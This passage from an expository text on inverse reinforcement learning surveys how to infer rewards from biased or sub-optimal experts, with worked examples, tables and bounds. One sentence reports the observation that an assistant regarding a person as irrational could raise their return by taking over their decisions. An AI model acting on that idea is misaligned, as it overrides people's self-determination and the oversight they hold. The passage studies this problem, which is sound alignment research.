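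Existing models of mistakes are also very simple. Most add random noise or make better actions more likely than worse ones. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce, and Christiano doubts that describing all their imperfections is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. He also thinks the question may have no well-defined answer.

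He accepts that simple models of mistakes work in narrow domains. People driving from one place to another are roughly rational, so a learner can treat their errors as noise. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make part of this argument precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their learner knows the environment and a deterministic expert's whole policy $\pi$, so it has nothing more to learn from watching the expert.

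One model of the expert consists of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the expert's skill, biases and errors. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the expert if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the expert's policy. The learner knows only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

Without further assumptions, every reward fits. For any $R$, the learner can choose a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The operator who services the machine in the first shift and runs it in the second could therefore be any of these:

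| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: maximises expected return | The original reward $R$ | The operator protects the machine in order to run it later |
| Anti-rational: minimises expected return | $-R$ | The operator wants breakdowns and no output, and always chooses the worst plan for getting them |
| Indifferent: returns this policy for any reward | Zero | The operator follows a routine and wants nothing |
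| Greedy: maximises immediate reward | 1 for each action the operator takes, 0 for others | The operator likes each action for its own sake |

An assistant that took $-R$ to be the operator's reward would service the machine in both shifts and never run it. Its return under $R$ would be zero, the lowest any policy can get.

If the expert is optimal, observing it in other environments, such as one where the machine never breaks, narrows the set of possible rewards. But an anti-rational operator with reward $-R$ behaves exactly like a rational one with reward $R$ in every environment, so we cannot tell them apart by any experiment on behaviour.

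The possible loss is large. Suppose one of two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, has reward 1 and the other has reward −1, and the learner has no idea which is which. The bad action loses 2 compared with the good one. An agent that takes $a_1$ with probability $q$ loses $2(1-q)$ on average if $a_1$ is the good action and $2q$ if it is the bad one. At least one of these losses is 1 or more, which is half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and co-authors that generalises this: if any reward is possible, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

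### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

An anti-rational operator seems contrived, so a natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
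2. A short program can also turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. These pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit.
3. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so $(-p,-R)$ is about as simple as $(p,R)$.
4. A pair that matches our own judgements about what the expert wants, and where it errs, is much more complex than the simplest pairs.

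The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but choosing that language would require knowing which pair is right.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. A pair that reflects one such judgement therefore contains information that is not in the policy.

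Even if the conjecture is false, the third step shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. One proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the indifferent and greedy pairs, but a learner could combine them by using one in some states and the other in the rest. The requirement also does not exclude $(-p,-R)$, since changing the sign barely affects the complexity of either part.

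### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The algorithms for optimal and soft-optimal experts already make such an assumption, which excludes the anti-rational planner, so the theorem does not contradict their guarantees. It is hard to find an assumption that is weak enough to be true of people but strong enough to identify what they want.

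This matters in practice because a complete policy includes what a person does when manipulated. If somebody buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may want the product, or the advertisement may have caused a mistake. The policy is the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an assistant that regards a person as irrational could raise the person's return by taking over their decisions. Their model does not yet include self-determination, so it cannot count this as a loss.

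Evidence other than behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are so strong that only one unlikely hand could beat them, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in the game instead of folding. Here are two programs that would make this choice:

- The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. Alice wants the money.
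- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confidence and stays in if it is below one half. Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win.

A learner that could read Alice's program would know which it was. This kind of evidence is potentially available for AI systems, because a learner can inspect their programs and weights. But the learner has to know what the quantities inside the program represent, and the variables in neural networks and brains aren't labelled. The learner would therefore need assumptions about how to interpret the internal workings as well as the behaviour.

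### Learning a bias from several tasks

If a person makes the same kinds of mistake in many tasks, a learner might be able to infer the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributed the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

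Shah and colleagues assume that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the anti-rational planner, so they also assume either that the learner is given the expert's reward in some of the tasks or that the expert is close to optimal. In the first case, the learner fits a planner to the tasks with known rewards and then uses it to infer the remaining rewards. In the second, it starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the expert's behavior.

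The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The experiments used 8,000 policies from simulated experts on small grid maps with non-zero rewards on seven squares. One of the 12 experts was optimal, others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and the rest were noisy versions of these.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the plan's true reward as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each method predicted the expert's actions after the walls had moved.

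| Method | Reward obtained, average over 12 experts | Reward obtained, optimal expert | Actions predicted, optimal expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal expert | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume a soft-optimal expert | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
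| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Plan exactly, without learning any bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the bias gave better rewards on average than assuming a fixed model. But the method with the most accurate action predictions inferred almost useless rewards. It obtained the same 2.6 per cent for all 12 experts, which suggests that its rewards were unrelated to what the experts wanted. Exact planning gave the best reward for the optimal expert but the worst predictions. These results fit Christiano's argument that predictive accuracy is the wrong test for a model of mistakes.

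The network also plans imperfectly. When the expert was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the reward obtained from 86.9 to 98.1 per cent, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this kind of error outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Better networks could reduce this error. The assumption that people plan alike across tasks is harder to satisfy, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so make different mistakes, in different kinds of task.

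### Experts who are nearly optimal

A learner may assume only that the expert's mistakes are small. Lazzati and colleagues then define the feasible set as every reward under which the expert's return falls short of the best possible return by an amount within a known range.

In the one-step environment where $a_1$ has reward $\theta$ and $a_2$ has reward 0, even a small permitted shortfall can leave the direction of the expert's preference open:

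| What the learner knows | Values of $\theta$ that fit |
|---|---|
| The expert always takes $a_1$ and is optimal | 0 to 1 |
| The expert always takes $a_1$ and loses at most 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 |
| The expert always takes $a_1$ and loses between 0.05 and 0.1 | −0.1 to −0.05 |

If the expert may lose up to 0.1, it may be taking $a_1$ although $a_2$ is slightly better. If the learner knows that the expert loses at least 0.05, then $a_2$ must be better, contrary to what the behaviour suggests, because always taking $a_1$ is a mistake only if $a_1$ is worse.

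The upper limit on the shortfall rules out a strong preference for $a_2$. It also makes copying the expert fairly safe, since an agent that always takes $a_1$ loses at most 0.1. An agent that switched to $a_2$ could gain up to 0.1 if $\theta$ is negative, but could lose up to 1 if it is positive. To improve on the expert, the learner needs to know the sign of $\theta$, which the limit on the shortfall doesn't determine.

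Lazzati and colleagues extend (non)compatibility to such experts by measuring how far the shortfall lies outside the permitted range. If the range is 0 to 0.1, the expert who always takes $a_1$ has a shortfall of 0.3 under the reward $\theta = -0.3$, so that reward's (non)compatibility is 0.2. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, can estimate this version at the same rates as for an optimal expert. The measure still cannot identify the right reward among those whose shortfall is within the range.

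### Learning from worse experts

Mistakes can be useful if the learner also knows an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and beginners. The paper assumes that one expert is optimal and that the learner knows an upper limit $\xi_i$ on how much each other expert $i$ loses from any starting state.

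Suppose the optimal expert takes $a_1$, and another expert takes $a_2$ and loses at most 0.1 by doing so. The first choice implies that $\theta$ is at least 0, and the second implies that it is at most 0.1. If there is one state and each action's reward can be any value between −1 and 1, the rewards that fit the optimal expert fill half of a square. Adding the second expert leaves a narrow strip along the diagonal, with about a tenth of that area.

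In longer problems, the other experts limit the losses $A(s,a)$ from actions that the optimal expert never takes. Poiani and colleagues consider an agent that acts forever with a discount factor $\gamma$. For every starting state $s'$, their condition is

$$\sum_s d^{\,i}_{s'}(s) \sum_{a:\,\pi^E(a\mid s)=0} \pi_i(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \;\le\; \xi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of expert $i$ and $d^{\,i}_{s'}(s)$ is the discounted number of times it can expect to visit state $s$. The left-hand side adds up everything the expert loses by departing from the optimal expert's actions.

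For example, suppose a beginner always brakes at a corner where the professional never does, and loses at most 0.1 in total. If the beginner passes the corner once, braking there loses at most 0.1. If the beginner instead brakes on only one pass in ten, braking could lose as much as 1 each time. If the beginner were at this corner at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted number of visits would be 10, so always braking could lose at most 0.01 each time.

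A worse expert is therefore most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well. If it behaves identically, or if $\xi_i$ is as large as the greatest possible loss, it adds no information. A worse expert also leaves the values $V$ in the formula for feasible rewards as free as before, apart from the limits on the size of rewards.

The learner needs to know only which actions an optimal expert sometimes takes, but for a worse expert the condition depends on the probability of each action. If $\xi_i = 0.05$ and the beginner brakes with probability 0.10 on a single pass, the loss from braking is at most 0.5. A learner that estimated the probability as 0.08 would allow a loss of up to 0.625.

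Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning the set to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{q_0^2\,S\log(1/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{\max_i \xi_i}{\pi_{\min}} < 1,$$

samples of the worse experts' choices, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which they take their actions. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore quadruples this cost, whereas the cost of finding an optimal expert's support doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. A learner that knows all the policies avoids both costs.

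The learner also needs $\xi_i$, a limit on losses under a reward it has not yet inferred. Lap times would provide such a limit if drivers cared only about lap times, but then the learner would already know most of the reward. In other cases, the value of the limit is a normative assumption.

### Using the wrong model of the expert

When the policy is known exactly, some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. If a soft-optimal expert has $\lambda = 1$ and the learner assumes $\lambda = 2$, the formula for the reward gives the correct set of rewards, each doubled, and doubling a reward does not change how it ranks policies.

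Errors about the expert's beliefs can do harm. Suppose the operator thinks that running the machine breaks it with probability 0.2, when the true probability is 0.6, and therefore runs it in both shifts. The learner knows that running a working machine is worth 1 and servicing it 0, but not the cost $c$ of a shift with a broken machine. If it assumes that the operator knows the true probability, running first must be at least as good as servicing first:

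$$1 + 0.4 - 0.6c \;\ge\; 1,$$

so $c$ can be at most 0.67. The true cost is 1. An agent trained on the inferred reward would repeat the operator's mistake. A learner that knew about the operator's false belief would use 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.4 and 0.6, and would find only that $c$ is at most 4, which includes the true value.

The simulations by Shah and colleagues show that the effect of a wrong model depends on the task. For the six experts without noise, the exact planner averaged 96 per cent of the maximum reward, although it did not model the biases of five of them. For the six noisy experts, it averaged 48 per cent. One likely reason is that a biased expert still tends to reach the best square, though by a poor route, so the learner can identify that square. If the learner expects near-optimal choices, it can explain a noisy expert's actions only by inferring the wrong rewards.

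A bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice between two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimistic person risks going for the larger one.

For example, suppose the rewards are 1 and 4, the penalty for falling into the hole is 10, and the chance of falling is one half. Going for the larger reward has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational person walks away, which reveals little about the two rewards. An optimist who puts the chance of falling at 0.1 expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and goes for it. A learner that accounts for this optimism can infer which reward is larger, but one that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would infer that the chosen reward is worth at least 10.

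### An unknown discount factor

Many algorithms assume the expert's discount factor or horizon is known, although an observer may not know how far ahead the expert looks. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) treats a reward as feasible if the expert is optimal under it for at least one discount factor.

Suppose an expert can take a reward of $x$ now or a reward of 1 at the next step. Waiting is optimal if $\gamma \ge x$. If $\gamma$ is known to be 0.9, waiting implies that $x$ is at most 0.9, and taking $x$ now implies that it is at least 0.9. If $\gamma$ could be anything between 0 and 1, waiting implies only that $x$ is below 1, and taking $x$ now implies only that it is positive. An expert who takes $x$ now may value the later reward far more but discount it heavily.

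A discount factor of zero gives the greedy planner, which produces any given deterministic policy if the reward function rewards each action that policy takes. Uncertainty about the discount factor is therefore a limited form of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

When demonstrations are scarce, a discount factor below the true one can nevertheless give better results. Xu and colleagues compare the expert's policy with the optimal policy for the inferred reward and discount factor. If the true discount factor is $\gamma_0$, the learner uses a smaller $\gamma$ and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

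$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded choices and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal with discount factor $\gamma$. The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because more policies can be optimal for a more far-sighted agent, which makes it easier to fit the wrong one. The second term is the error from using too small a discount factor, and it is zero when $\gamma = \gamma_0$.

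A learner that knows the policy has no error from limited data, so this reason for choosing a smaller $\gamma$ does not apply. With $\gamma_0 = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the second term is 5, half of the largest possible return.

This is a worst-case bound. Even with the wrong discount factor, a learner can often find a reward that reproduces the known policy exactly in the original environment, in which case the error appears only when the environment changes. Suppose the expert has $\gamma_0 = 0.9$ and can take $x = 0.8$ now or wait one step for a reward of 1. The expert waits. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ might infer $x = 0.4$, which also makes waiting optimal. If the delay increases to two steps, the expert still waits, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$ is more than 0.8, but an agent with the inferred reward and discount factor takes $x$ immediately, because $0.5^2 = 0.25$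 is less than 0.4.

Xu and colleagues propose learning the discount factor and the reward together by cross-validation. The learner fits both to some of the demonstrations and chooses the discount factor that best predicts the rest. They report that experiments on four tasks support their analysis. When the policy is known, cross-validation within the same environment cannot help choose the discount factor, because every pair of reward and discount factor that reproduces the policy predicts the expert equally well. To tell whether $x$ is 0.8 or 0.4 in the example, the learner would have to see what the expert does when the delay changes.
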